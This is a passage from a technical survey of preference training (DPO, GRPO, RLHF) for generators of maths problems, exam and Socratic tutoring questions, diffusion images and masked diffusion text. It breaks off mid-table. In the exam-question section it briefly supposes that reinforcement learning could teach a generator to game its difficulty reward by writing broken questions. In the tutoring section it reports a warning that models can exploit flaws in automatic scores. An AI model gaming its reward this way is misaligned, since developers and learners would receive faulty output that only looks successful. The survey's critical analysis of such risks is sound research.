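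The researchers first checked that the difficult problems made better training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct separately on three sets of 192,000 problems with solutions. Its average score on five mathematics tests was 56.6 after training on difficult problems, 53.3 after training on a random selection and 45.1 after training on easy ones. Training on the full set of 558,000 problems gave 59.2.

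They then trained an 8-billion-parameter generator on the difficult problems alone. AdaptThink classed 88% of the generator's output as difficult, but it had also selected the training problems, so this mainly confirms that the generator learned to imitate them. The researchers didn't check whether the new problems were solvable. Qwen3-8B wrote one solution to each, and filtering removed about 43% of the examples.

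| 192,000 generated problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Generator trained on difficult problems, output filtered | 58.4 |
| Generator trained on difficult problems, no filtering | 55.3 |
| Generator trained on all problems, no filtering | 50.4 |

Selecting the generator's training examples raised the score by about 5 points, and filtering its output raised it by another 3. With 1.15 million generated examples added to the original data, the average rose from 59.2 to 65.9. The study did not compare SFT with DPO, but its results show that SFT can shift a generator towards difficult problems if the training examples are all difficult.

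One of the filters may have kept impossible problems more often than solvable ones. It removed a problem if the model about to be trained already gave the same answer as Qwen3-8B, and two models are less likely to agree when there is no correct answer. Pei and colleagues argue that even incorrect solutions can teach useful reasoning, which would also help explain why ScaleQuest's gain in solvability had so little effect.

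### Reinforcement learning and the limits of the checker

*CoDiQ* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, to train a generator to make existing problems harder. The generator tries to increase a problem's difficulty up to eight times, stopping if a version is easier than the last or if the verifier, Qwen3-32B, labels it unsolvable. The generator started as Qwen3-8B and was trained on 1,173 cases in which that model had failed at one of these steps.

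The reward combines the verifier's confidence c, which counts as at least 0.5, with the change in difficulty Δ:

- 0 if the new problem is unsolvable, repetitive or easier
- 0.6c if it is equally difficult
- 0.2c + 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2Δ) if it is harder

Difficulty runs from 0 to 1. With c = 0.9, an equally difficult problem gets a reward of 0.54, a slightly harder one with Δ = 0.1 gets 0.836, and the largest possible increase gets 0.98. A large increase therefore adds little reward over a small one but risks losing all of it, which favours small, safe increases. A preference pair can't encode this trade-off, because its label doesn't include the size of the difference.

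Longer reasoning made the models' problems harder but less often solvable, especially for small models. Reinforcement learning eased this trade-off. The hardest solvable problems from the trained generator averaged 58.5 on a relative difficulty scale from 0 to 100, compared with 45.8 for the same model given only the prompt and 54.8 for Qwen3-32B.

Three experts with doctorates examined 200 of the problems. They found that 82% of those the verifier had accepted were sound and 90% of those it had rejected were flawed. Some of the wrongly rejected problems were too hard for the verifier, which classified them as unsolvable. Peng and colleagues call this the "Verifier Paradox". It limits how difficult the problems can get, however good the generator is.

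They also used the problems to train Qwen3-4B in three stages of increasing difficulty. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 63.1% to 70.6%, compared with 64.3% after reinforcement learning on the original data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 6.3-point difference amounts to about two problems.

### Problems at the edge of a solver's ability

Other recent generators are meant to produce problems that a particular solver gets right only some of the time. If the solver's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, GRPO has no difference between them to learn from. If the solver succeeds with probability p, the variance of a right-or-wrong score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.9.

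The best level of difficulty therefore rises as the solver improves, and stored preference pairs go out of date. Li and colleagues remeasured influence for a second round. Reinforcement learning can update the reward throughout training, but running a solver several times on every new problem is slow. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) separates checking that a problem is valid, which takes little compute, from measuring how useful it is to the solver, which takes much more. It trains the generator with "probe" rewards that stand in for the usefulness measure and take less compute. In one of its tasks, the generator writes software bugs for a solver to fix, and a valid bug must make a previously passing test fail.

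*D²Evo* (2026) keeps the solver in the process as a frozen copy from the previous round. Its generator receives a real problem of medium difficulty with a solution, and earns a reward for writing a new problem that is also of medium difficulty for that solver. In *OpenSIR* (2025), one model both writes and solves the problems. Training favours new kinds of problem, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to its initial state, as in RLHF.

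Both methods treat the solver's most common answer as correct, since nobody has written a solution. This makes some faulty problems look useful. If five of eight attempts at a contradictory problem happen to agree, the solver's success rate appears to be 62.5%, close to the ideal.

*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) instead uses a verifier to reward problems that are both valid and difficult. It tests the approach on general mathematics and on indefinite integrals, where an answer is easy to check by differentiating it.

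## Exam questions and tutoring questions

For the generators in the previous section, harder problems were usually better as long as they were solvable. A teacher setting an exam, however, often wants a particular difficulty, so the best question depends on the request. Tomikawa and Uto (2025), in *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write questions at a requested difficulty. The generator receives a reading passage and a number from −3 (easiest) to 3 (hardest), then writes a question, the correct answer and three wrong options (distractors).

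### The Rasch model

The number is a difficulty on the scale of the Rasch model, which belongs to item response theory, the branch of statistics that test designers use to put learners and questions on a common scale. A learner of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the learner and the question as competitors. A learner with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. If many learners answer the same questions, a program can estimate all the abilities and difficulties from their right and wrong answers.

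### Question-answering systems in place of learners

The training questions came from RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice reading questions written by English teachers. Its training set has 87,866 questions but no difficulty values. Collecting enough answers from people to estimate them would have been expensive, so the researchers used question-answering systems instead.

Ten small language models, all versions of BERT and its successors, were each trained on a separate part of RACE. Retraining only the final layer of each model on between 10% and 100% of that data produced 100 systems of varying ability. Random guessing gets 25% of four-option questions right, so every system that scored below 30% was dropped. The remaining 77 answered all the training questions, and the Rasch model converted the results into a difficulty for each question.

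These systems are a questionable substitute for a class of pupils because they are variants of at most ten models, so they probably share many mistakes. Discussing an earlier version of the method in *From Model to Classroom*, Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues (2025) doubt that such systems answer as students do.

The Rasch model also doesn't account for guessing. The median system had an ability of −0.08, so the formula gives it a 25% chance of answering correctly at a difficulty of about 1 and an 11% chance at a difficulty of 2, which is worse than guessing. A question rated 2 therefore tends to lead the systems to a wrong option. It may have a tempting distractor, or the answer marked as correct may be wrong.

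### Pairs in which both questions are sound

Training began with SFT, in which the model learned to write each teacher's question given the passage and the estimated difficulty. For DPO, the researchers kept the same inputs and used those questions as the chosen outputs. Each rejected output was another teacher's question about the same passage, picked at random. The table illustrates this with two invented questions about a lighthouse keeper.

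| Requested difficulty | Chosen question | Rejected question |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | In which year did the keeper arrive? | Why did the keeper probably leave the letter unopened? |
| 1.5 | Why did the keeper probably leave the letter unopened? | In which year did the keeper arrive? |

A rejected question's only flaw is that its difficulty doesn't match the request. With two questions per passage, each is chosen once and rejected once. With more, each is still rejected once on average.

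A generator can therefore lower the average loss only by using the requested difficulty. If it favoured the same question whatever the request, raising the margin to 1 in the first row would make the margin in the second row −1, and the average loss would rise from 0.69 to 0.81. SFT probably gives the generator less incentive to use the difficulty, because most of the SFT loss comes from predicting the wording of a question, and most of the words depend little on the difficulty. The DPO stage only rearranged the SFT data and needed no new questions or labels.

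However, picking the rejected question at random can produce pairs that barely differ in difficulty. Two questions about one passage might have difficulties of 0.50 and 0.52, and that pair counts as much as one with difficulties of −2 and 2. The estimates are not nearly precise enough to separate 0.50 from 0.52. Even if the 77 systems made independent errors and each had a 50% chance of answering correctly, the standard error of a difficulty would be about 0.23. The label on such a pair is therefore close to arbitrary, and requiring a minimum gap in difficulty would have removed the pair.

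### Whether this is the RLHF objective

Tomikawa and Uto also write an RLHF objective for their task, with the negative squared error between the requested difficulty and the generated question's difficulty as the reward. DPO on these pairs doesn't solve that optimisation, although they describe DPO as mathematically equivalent to RLHF and say that it solves the same optimisation using only the original dataset.

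The chosen question has exactly the requested difficulty, so its reward is 0. If the rejected question's difficulty differs by g, its reward is −g². Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chosen question should then win with probability σ(g²), but in the training data it always wins.

| Gap in difficulty | Difference in reward | Chosen question should win | Chosen question wins in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
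| 0.1 | 0.01 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 56% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 100% |

DPO could recover the squared-error reward only if the labels followed the third column. The actual pairs would be the same under any reward that ranks an exact match first, so they contain no information about squared error. Also, no pair contains both a near miss and a wide miss.

Another difference is that RLHF would have the generator write questions and the 77 systems answer them during training. Here DPO trains the generator only on teachers' questions, so the difficulty of its own questions isn't measured until training is over. This may have been lucky, because the squared-error reward doesn't penalise faulty questions, and a question with the wrong answer marked as correct looks difficult. Reinforcement learning might have trained the generator to meet requests for hard questions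 by writing broken ones.

### How closely the questions matched the request

The researchers requested a question at each of 61 difficulties, from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1, for 300 unseen passages. The 77 systems then answered the resulting 18,300 questions from each model. The mean absolute error in difficulty fell from 1.41 after SFT to 1.07 after DPO. A generator that always wrote questions of difficulty 0 would have an error of 1.52.

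An error of 1.07 is still large. A learner who should have a 50% chance of answering correctly would instead have a chance of about 74% or 26%.

The next table gives the average question difficulty at three of the requested levels. It includes GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that was given 30 sets of examples in its prompt but was not trained on the task.

| Requested | SFT | DPO | GPT-4.1 mini, prompted |
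|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.25 | −1.89 | −1.22 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.32 | −1.55 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.18 | −1.21 |

The SFT model's questions stayed too close to the middle of the difficulty scale, and DPO mostly corrected this. The DPO model's averages are close to the requested values, so most of the remaining error must come from variation among individual questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote easy questions whatever difficulty was requested, and giving it fewer examples didn't help.

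Tomikawa and Uto also calculated how useful the questions would be in an adaptive test, which matches each question to the current estimate of the learner's ability. They measured this with Fisher information, which in the Rasch model equals the variance P(1 − P) from the previous section, so its maximum is 0.25. For learners whose ability equalled the requested difficulty, the average information rose from 0.163 to 0.186.

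The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.5 requires total information of 4, which would take about 25 questions from the SFT model, 22 from the DPO model or 16 perfectly matched ones. These figures assume that the questions fit the Rasch model.

Many of the generated questions are unusable. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each question had exactly one correct option, and 72% of the SFT model's questions passed, compared with 76% of the DPO model's and 91% of the teachers'. Teachers had written both the preferred and the rejected question in each pair, so the pairs gave DPO little signal for improving on this. A developer would still have to find and discard about a quarter of the generated questions.

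Faulty questions also make the difficulty results harder to interpret, because some may have counted as successful hard questions. However, among the answerable questions alone, fewer required only matching words in the passage and more required combining several sentences as the requested difficulty rose. This trend was stronger after DPO than after SFT.

### Socratic questions with deliberate faults

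A tutor's question should help a student find the answer without giving it away. In *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization*, Ashok Kumar and Lan (2024) trained a model to ask novice programmers such questions about bugs in their code. They used an existing dataset of dialogues between students and instructors, with 135 for training and 16 for testing. Many of the instructor's turns have several acceptable questions.

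In one dialogue, a student's function should return the largest elements of a list. It passes the largest value to Python's pop(), which removes the item at a given position, so the program removes the wrong item or crashes. The student suspects that pop() is the problem but doesn't know why. One of the human questions asks the student to look up and describe what pop() does. Each rejected question has one of four faults.

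| Fault | Why the question is invalid | Example, condensed |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | It draws attention away from the bug | What happens if the list is empty? |
| Repeated | The instructor has already asked it | Do you know what might be the issue? |
| Direct | It reveals the bug | Should you be using pop() to remove the largest element? |
| Premature | It suggests a fix before the student has found the bug | Have you considered remove() instead of pop()? |

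GPT-4 wrote the invalid questions from a definition and an example of each fault. The researchers then used a separate GPT-4 prompt to classify the questions, and kept the 72% that it placed in one of the four categories. It labelled another 27% as good questions, so GPT-4 often failed to write a bad question when asked for one. Pairing each human question with every invalid question for the same turn gave 2,500 pairs. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, followed by DPO at β = 0.1.

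*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) uses a related approach. Its method designates the preferred response in advance, then generates one that contrasts with it along chosen teaching dimensions.

### Results against SFT and prompting

Ashok Kumar and Lan compared the models' questions with the human ones using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, and BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. The table gives the F1 scores, which penalise both missing and surplus questions.

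| Method | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 17.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 17.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2, prompted to reason first | 13.2 | 41.0 |
| SFT, one question | 17.2 | 36.8 |
| DPO, one question | 17.1 | 40.3 |
| SFT, five questions | 17.1 | 41.1 |
| DPO, five questions | 18.3 | 42.0 |

DPO did better than SFT in three of the four comparisons, but by at most 3.5 points, and the test set had only 16 dialogues. The prompted GPT models did better on BERTScore.

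These scores are also a poor guide to quality. When GPT-4 had to reason first, it scored only 8.1 and 19.5 because many of its questions matched none of the human ones. Yet the dataset's creators had read this version's questions and judged them the best.

A more basic problem is that the researchers didn't count how often each model's questions had the four faults DPO was meant to reduce. They print one dialogue in which the DPO model's questions look clearly better than the SFT model's, because some of the SFT model's questions reveal the bug. That is encouraging, but the study provides little evidence that DPO reduced those faults.

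### Wrong for this request or wrong in itself

The question about the unopened letter suits a teacher who wants a hard question, but not one who wants an easy question. A question that gives away a bug, however, is a poor Socratic question in almost any dialogue. This difference affects what a generator can learn from the pairs.

In the reading pairs, the preferred question depends on the requested difficulty, so the generator has to use that difficulty. In the debugging pairs, people wrote the chosen questions and GPT-4 wrote the rejected ones. A generator could therefore lower the loss by making anything that sounds like GPT-4 less probable, without using the student's problem.

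The division isn't exact. The repeated question in the table copies the instructor's previous question word for word, so it was a good question one turn earlier. A premature suggestion might also be acceptable once the student has found the bug. The generator can learn from these faults to take account of the dialogue, provided it doesn't rely on style instead.

Preference pairs in which the rejected question is wrong only because it doesn't match the request can train a generator to follow requests, but they can't train it to avoid faults that neither question has. A generator of exam questions needs both abilities, so a developer could add pairs in which both questions share a passage and requested difficulty but only the chosen one is answerable. Tomikawa and Uto suggest something similar for future work, with another model judging the generated questions.

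### Trying exam questions on students

No learner answered the questions from the DPO model, so it is unclear whether people would find them as difficult as the 77 systems did. Asking a language model to estimate the difficulty is not a safe alternative. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026), two recent models wrote questions for data science lectures and labelled each as easy, medium or hard. Students gave 7,888 answers to 311 of them. The correlation between the labels and the actual difficulty was only 0.06, although about 70% of the questions were never answered incorrectly, which left little variation to predict. The questions labelled hard differed from the others mainly in being longer.

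Simulated students may do better if they learn from real answers. *SMART* (2025) uses DPO to train the simulated students instead of the question writer. The model receives a student's ability, and the chosen answer is the one to which an item response model assigns a higher probability for that student. The chosen answer can therefore be wrong when a weak student faces a hard question. On a dataset of real student responses, this method predicted the difficulty of new questions better than other methods.

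*A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (Hwang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to control difficulty without training the generator. It defines eight levels by features such as vocabulary, sentence length and the reasoning required, and several copies of a model revise each question until it meets all the constraints. Experts compared pairs of questions from neighbouring levels, and their consensus matched the intended order 76% of the time, compared with 57% when GPT-5 received the same constraints in a single prompt. Revising the options could take up to 100 rounds, and no examinees tried the questions.

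Leite and colleagues gave 284 Portuguese primary school pupils both human-written and generated reading questions. Experts first removed faulty questions, including 12 of the 45 written by people and 12 of the 45 from GPT-4o. Pupils got about 23% of the remaining human-written questions wrong, and between 20% and 23% of the generated ones, depending on the generator. The human-written questions separated strong pupils from weak ones slightly better, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Generated questions can work about as well as human-written ones after careful filtering, although this study didn't train its generators to control difficulty.

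### Judging a tutor's turn by the student's next answer

For tutoring, researchers can ask whether a question helps the student to answer correctly. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, built preference pairs on this basis. At each turn of a mathematics dialogue, they collected candidate replies from human tutors and three language models. A student model predicted the probability y that the student's next answer would be correct, and GPT-4o scored the reply's teaching quality r, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1. The combined score was

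s = 0.5y + 0.5r

Two replies formed a pair only if their scores differed by more than 0.1. The reading study had no such threshold. For example, two replies with perfect teaching scores but predicted success rates of 0.84 and 0.59 would have combined scores of 0.92 and 0.795. These differ by 0.125, so the replies narrowly qualify.

The reference policy was a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to imitate GPT-4o. DPO raised its average predicted success rate from 0.47 to 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o, and its teaching score from 8.93 to 9.37 out of 10. The DPO model did this mainly by setting smaller tasks. In a problem about the profit on strawberries, GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total, while the DPO model asked only for half of $50.

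Smaller steps may help a struggling student, but a student can also answer an easy question without learning much. The evidence that the prediction reflects real students is also weak. GPT-3.5 played the students in the test dialogues. Two university students ranked the tutors' replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, and they favoured the DPO model, but their rankings barely agreed with each other.

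A later study, *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026), compared simulated replies with what middle school students wrote in real dialogues. With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 2% of the students' errors. An 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 7% after SFT and 5% after DPO. DPO improved most of the other measures, but the researchers warn that a model trained on automatic scores can exploit flaws in those scores.

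### Tutoring questions with real learners

Such checks with people are still fairly uncommon. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined about 88 studies of tutoring models and found that 87.5% evaluated teaching quality, but only 38.6% measured a later outcome for the learner or the task.

Google trained its tutoring model, LearnLM, using human preferences and RLHF. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of the model with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who received LearnLM's support solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, while those tutored only by people solved 60.7%. Human tutors also praised its Socratic questions. The trial didn't include the same model without preference training, so it can't show what that training contributed.

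A good prompt may be enough in some settings. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) gave 400 adults three algebra problems and different kinds of feedback. One group discussed each answer with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was prompted to ask Socratic questions. These conversations led to a correct answer after 64% of errors. On later questions about the same skills, this group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the groups that read explanations, but it did no better on questions that went beyond those skills. It also spent nearly twice as long practising, which may account for some of the gain.

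In this experiment, the conversation began automatically after each answer. Asher and colleagues contrast this with a two-year trial of Khanmigo, a tutor that students could choose to consult. Students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors, and its effects on test scores were small. Preference training can improve the wording of a tutor's questions, but only students who see those questions can benefit.

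## Images and other outputs whose probability must be estimated

The generators in the earlier sections write text token by token, so the log-probabilities in the DPO loss can be computed exactly. Some image generators also produce their output token by token, so the ordinary loss applies to them. *HermesFlow* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, Emu3, whose developers ranked images by hand and trained it with DPO.

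Most image generators, however, are diffusion models, and finding the exact probability of a finished image under a diffusion model takes too much computation to be practical in training. Wallace and colleagues proposed Diffusion-DPO in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It replaces each log-probability with a measure of how well the model removes noise from the image. Researchers have since done something similar for language models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right.

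### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at a time, guided by a text prompt, until an image remains. To train one, developers take an existing image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

The noise level t runs from 0, a clean image, to T, which is almost pure noise. T is often 1,000. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt c, and predicts the noise. Its error is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise:

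e(x_t) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Training reduces this error on a huge collection of captioned images, but that doesn't necessarily produce the images people want (Liu, Shao and colleagues, *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, 2024). An image can look plausible but leave out something in the prompt.

### From a whole image to one denoising step

A diffusion model can reach the same picture through many different sequences of noisy images, and the picture's exact probability must account for all of them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes another way to calculate this probability, which treats generation as a smooth deterministic process and tracks how it stretches or compresses the space of images. The calculation takes a lot of computation, and training through the whole process can be unstable.

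Diffusion-DPO therefore works with the probability of a complete path from noise to image. This probability is a product with one factor per step, much as a text's probability has one factor per token. The implicit reward becomes β times the log of the ratio of the path's probability under the generator to its probability under the reference policy.

A preference dataset contains only finished images, not the paths of noisy intermediate images that led to them. Diffusion-DPO substitutes paths created by adding noise to each finished image. These would match the generator's own paths if it reversed the noising process perfectly, but real generators do so only approximately. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists this substitution as one of the method's two approximations.

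Diffusion-DPO saves computation by sampling a single step and multiplying its contribution by T, the number of steps. With 1,000 steps, computing the full margin for one pair of images would take 4,000 network runs, because both models must process both images at every step. Sampling one step takes four runs.

Estimating the margin from one sampled step changes the loss. If a path has two steps that contribute 3 and −1 to the margin, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.127. Sampling one step and doubling its contribution gives either 6 or −2, with losses of 0.002 and 2.127, which average 1.065. Because −log σ is convex, this average can never be lower than the true loss (Jensen's inequality), and the two are equal only if every step contributes the same amount. Training on single steps therefore minimises an upper bound on the path loss, and that bound can be loose.

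Each step draws the next image from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the predicted noise. The log-probability of an image falls with its squared distance from that centre. The trained and reference models use the same spread, so the log-ratio for one step reduces to a difference between their squared errors.

### The denoising form of the loss

Let e_θ be the error of the generator and e_ref that of the reference policy. The loss is

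L = −average of log σ( βTλ × [ (e_ref(x_t^w) − e_θ(x_t^w)) − (e_ref(x_t^l) − e_θ(x_t^l)) ] )

where x_t^w and x_t^l are noisy versions of the chosen and rejected images. The factor λ can vary with the noise level, but developers usually keep it constant. The first bracket is the generator's improvement over the reference policy at denoising the chosen image, and the second is its improvement on the rejected one. To lower the loss, the generator must denoise the chosen image better than the reference does, relative to the rejected image.

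*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,500 as an example of the product βTλ. At that value, a change in the fourth decimal place of the errors can move the loss substantially. Suppose the reference policy has errors of 0.2000 on the chosen image and 0.2100 on the rejected one, and the generator has errors of 0.1998 and 0.2102. The improvements are 0.0002 and −0.0002, so the margin is 2,500 × 0.0004 = 1 and the loss is 0.31.

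The gradient has the same form as before. Each step lowers the error on the chosen image and raises it on the rejected one, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) notes that the loss can also fall when both errors rise. This is the image version of a problem that a later section covers.

Li and colleagues object that the large multiplier scales the whole gradient as well as the margin, so developers compensate with learning rates as low as 10⁻⁸. They also argue that the weight vanishes too early for images, where fine detail benefits from many small updates. Their version removes the multiplier from outside the weight, replaces the logistic curve with a straight line and never lets the weight fall to zero. The straight line changes little, since it gives a weight of 0.30 at a margin of 1, where the logistic curve gives 0.27. The better results they report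 probably come more from the other changes, which include a reference policy that moves during training.

Li and colleagues also extend the loss to flow matching, the method behind many newer image generators. A flow-matching model predicts a velocity, the direction from image to noise, and usually follows it without randomness, so its steps have no probabilities to compare. They instead use a random process that has the same distribution of images at every noise level and whose steps have probabilities. The resulting loss is the same except that it compares errors in velocity.

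### Diffusion-DPO's data and results

Wallace and colleagues took their preference pairs from Pick-a-Pic. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) says people created this dataset on a website by writing prompts, comparing the resulting images and picking one or declaring a tie. According to *ToPO* (2026), the second version has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts after excluding ties, which make up about 12% of the comparisons. Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, two open models that are now old. Human evaluators preferred the trained SDXL's images to the original model's.

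Later studies, which use Diffusion-DPO as a baseline, allow a comparison with SFT on the chosen images alone. On SDXL with 500 prompts, *ToPO* reports PickScores of 22.26 for Diffusion-DPO and 21.48 for SFT, and ImageReward scores of 0.93 and 0.65. Both metrics are models that predict human preferences. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports PickScores of 21.58 for Diffusion-DPO and 21.69 for SFT, so using rejected images brought no visible advantage there. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the chosen images were better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own outputs, so imitating them helped, but no better than SDXL's. PickScore comes from the same project as Pick-a-Pic, so it is biased towards the preferences in the training pairs.

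*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also includes a human evaluation of the original SDXL, the Diffusion-DPO version and its own method. People preferred the new method's images in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality, and it needed about half the training time. By 2026, newer methods were trying to outperform Diffusion-DPO, but researchers were still using its dataset, Pick-a-Pic. *FestDPO* (2026), for example, uses it to train generators that produce an image in a few steps.

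### Image preference training in 2025 and 2026

Commercial developers adopted the method quickly. Liu and colleagues report that Stability AI used Diffusion-DPO on the large versions of Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes training with a flow-matching version of DPO and then with GRPO. For the DPO stage, annotators picked the best and worst images for a prompt. Qwen-Image's score on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions, rose from 0.87 after SFT to 0.91 after reinforcement learning, but that comparison doesn't show how much DPO contributed.

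Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) covers an open model with 8 billion parameters and describes a failure of the plain loss. A squared error has no upper limit, so the generator can keep widening the margin by getting worse and worse at denoising rejected images, until its internal representations collapse. Baidu's team added two "anchor" terms that lower the generator's error on both images:

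L_total = L_DPO + 0.35 × e_θ(chosen) + 0.15 × e_θ(rejected)

They set the multiplier on the margin, which they call β, to 0.05. The DPO term can therefore push the rejected image's error up with a strength of at most 0.05, while the anchor pushes it down with a strength of 0.15. If the code matches the printed formula, training always improves the denoising of both images, at first about three times as strongly for the chosen one. This is closer to SFT with unequal weights than to DPO. They also found that a few training steps were enough when the starting model was already good.

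Reinforcement learning has become a serious competitor to DPO. It needs new images during training, and each image takes dozens or hundreds of denoising steps, so sampling takes far more compute than it does for text. Even so, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth since mid-2025 in work on Flow-GRPO, which adds randomness to flow-matching models so that they can explore. *Lens* (2026) describes DPO-style methods as simpler and more stable than online reinforcement learning, but its own model uses reinforcement learning with detailed scoring rubrics. *Mage-Flow* (2026) likewise calls offline preference training a common component of image post-training, but adopts DiffusionNFT, which learns from good and bad images without estimating any likelihood. The survey of ten technical reports mentioned earlier found that many developers use both DPO and reinforcement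 learning. They can use DPO to learn from stored human choices with little compute, then apply reinforcement learning to whatever a program can score.

### Text written by unmasking tokens

Masked diffusion language models apply the same idea to text. They start with a row of hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. During training, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the rest.

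The chain rule doesn't give the probability of a finished text here, because the model could have filled in the tokens in many different orders. Researchers instead use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is never higher than the true log-probability. One version of the calculation hides a random number of tokens, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to them, and scales the sum to the full length of the text. The ELBO is the average of this result over every possible way of hiding tokens, so in practice a program can only estimate it from a few samples.

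An estimate from a single sample can be far off. If 10 tokens of a 100-token text are hidden, the model has plenty of context and might give each hidden token a log-probability of −0.2, so the estimate for the whole text is −20. If 90 are hidden, it might give each one −3, so the estimate is −300. With β = 0.1, these two estimates of the same quantity differ by 28 in implicit reward, while the margins in earlier examples were mostly below 3.

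In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed how this noise affects DPO. The estimated margin is correct on average, but the loss isn't, for the same reason as in the image example. The noise also distorts the weight. If the true margin is again 2 and the estimates are 6 and −2, the weight should be 0.12, but it is close to 0 for the first estimate and 0.88 for the second. The size of each update therefore depends partly on chance, and training makes large updates on some pairs that need little change. Zhu and colleagues proved that the bias in the loss is no larger than the average standard deviation of the estimated margin, so reducing the noise in the margin also limits the bias.

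### Reducing the noise

Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), takes eight samples for each estimate instead of one. It draws each sample at a different masking level, rather than hiding different tokens at the same level. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) supports this choice, finding that most of the variance comes from the masking level and much less from which tokens are hidden.

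VRPO also hides the same tokens for the generator and the reference policy. A masking that lowers one model's estimate of a text's probability usually lowers the other's too, so most of the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the error cancels completely. Diffusion-DPO already shares its noise in this way, because both models denoise the same noisy image.

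Zhu and colleagues applied VRPO to LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters whose only post-training had been SFT. They trained it for one pass through 350,000 preference pairs and named the result LLaDA 1.5. The table compares ways of sampling. HumanEval tests coding, and Arena-Hard consists of difficult user requests.

| Masking levels × samples at each | Same masks for both models | Variance of the margin | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
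|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 (LLaDA 1.5) | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

On GSM8K, DPO with a single sample raised the score by 1.5 points, and reducing the noise raised it by another 3.2. On Arena-Hard, most of the improvement came from DPO with a single sample. LLaDA 1.5 also beat the original model on the other six tests, although the gain on MATH was only 0.4 points. HumanEval has just 164 problems, so the 3-point gain there means five more problems solved.

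In the last row, using different masks for the two models multiplied the variance by about 1,000, yet the model still improved on GSM8K and had the best Arena-Hard score. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it may have benefited from seeing more varied data. Another likely reason is that the reference policy affects only the weight on each pair, so noise in its estimate changes the size of a step, but the step still favours the chosen output. Lower variance generally went with better scores, but the link is much weaker than the differences in variance would suggest.

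Eight samples take about eight times as much computation as one, though Zhu and colleagues put the total at less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining. It is unclear how much of the gain came from preferences, because some of the responses in the training pairs came from stronger models and the study didn't include a comparison with SFT on the chosen responses. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) has since trained the same LLaDA model with a method that needs only a good or bad label for each response.

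### What remains exact

The table compares the main steps of the derivation for the three kinds of generator.

| Step | Text written token by token | Images (Diffusion-DPO) | Text written by unmasking (VRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
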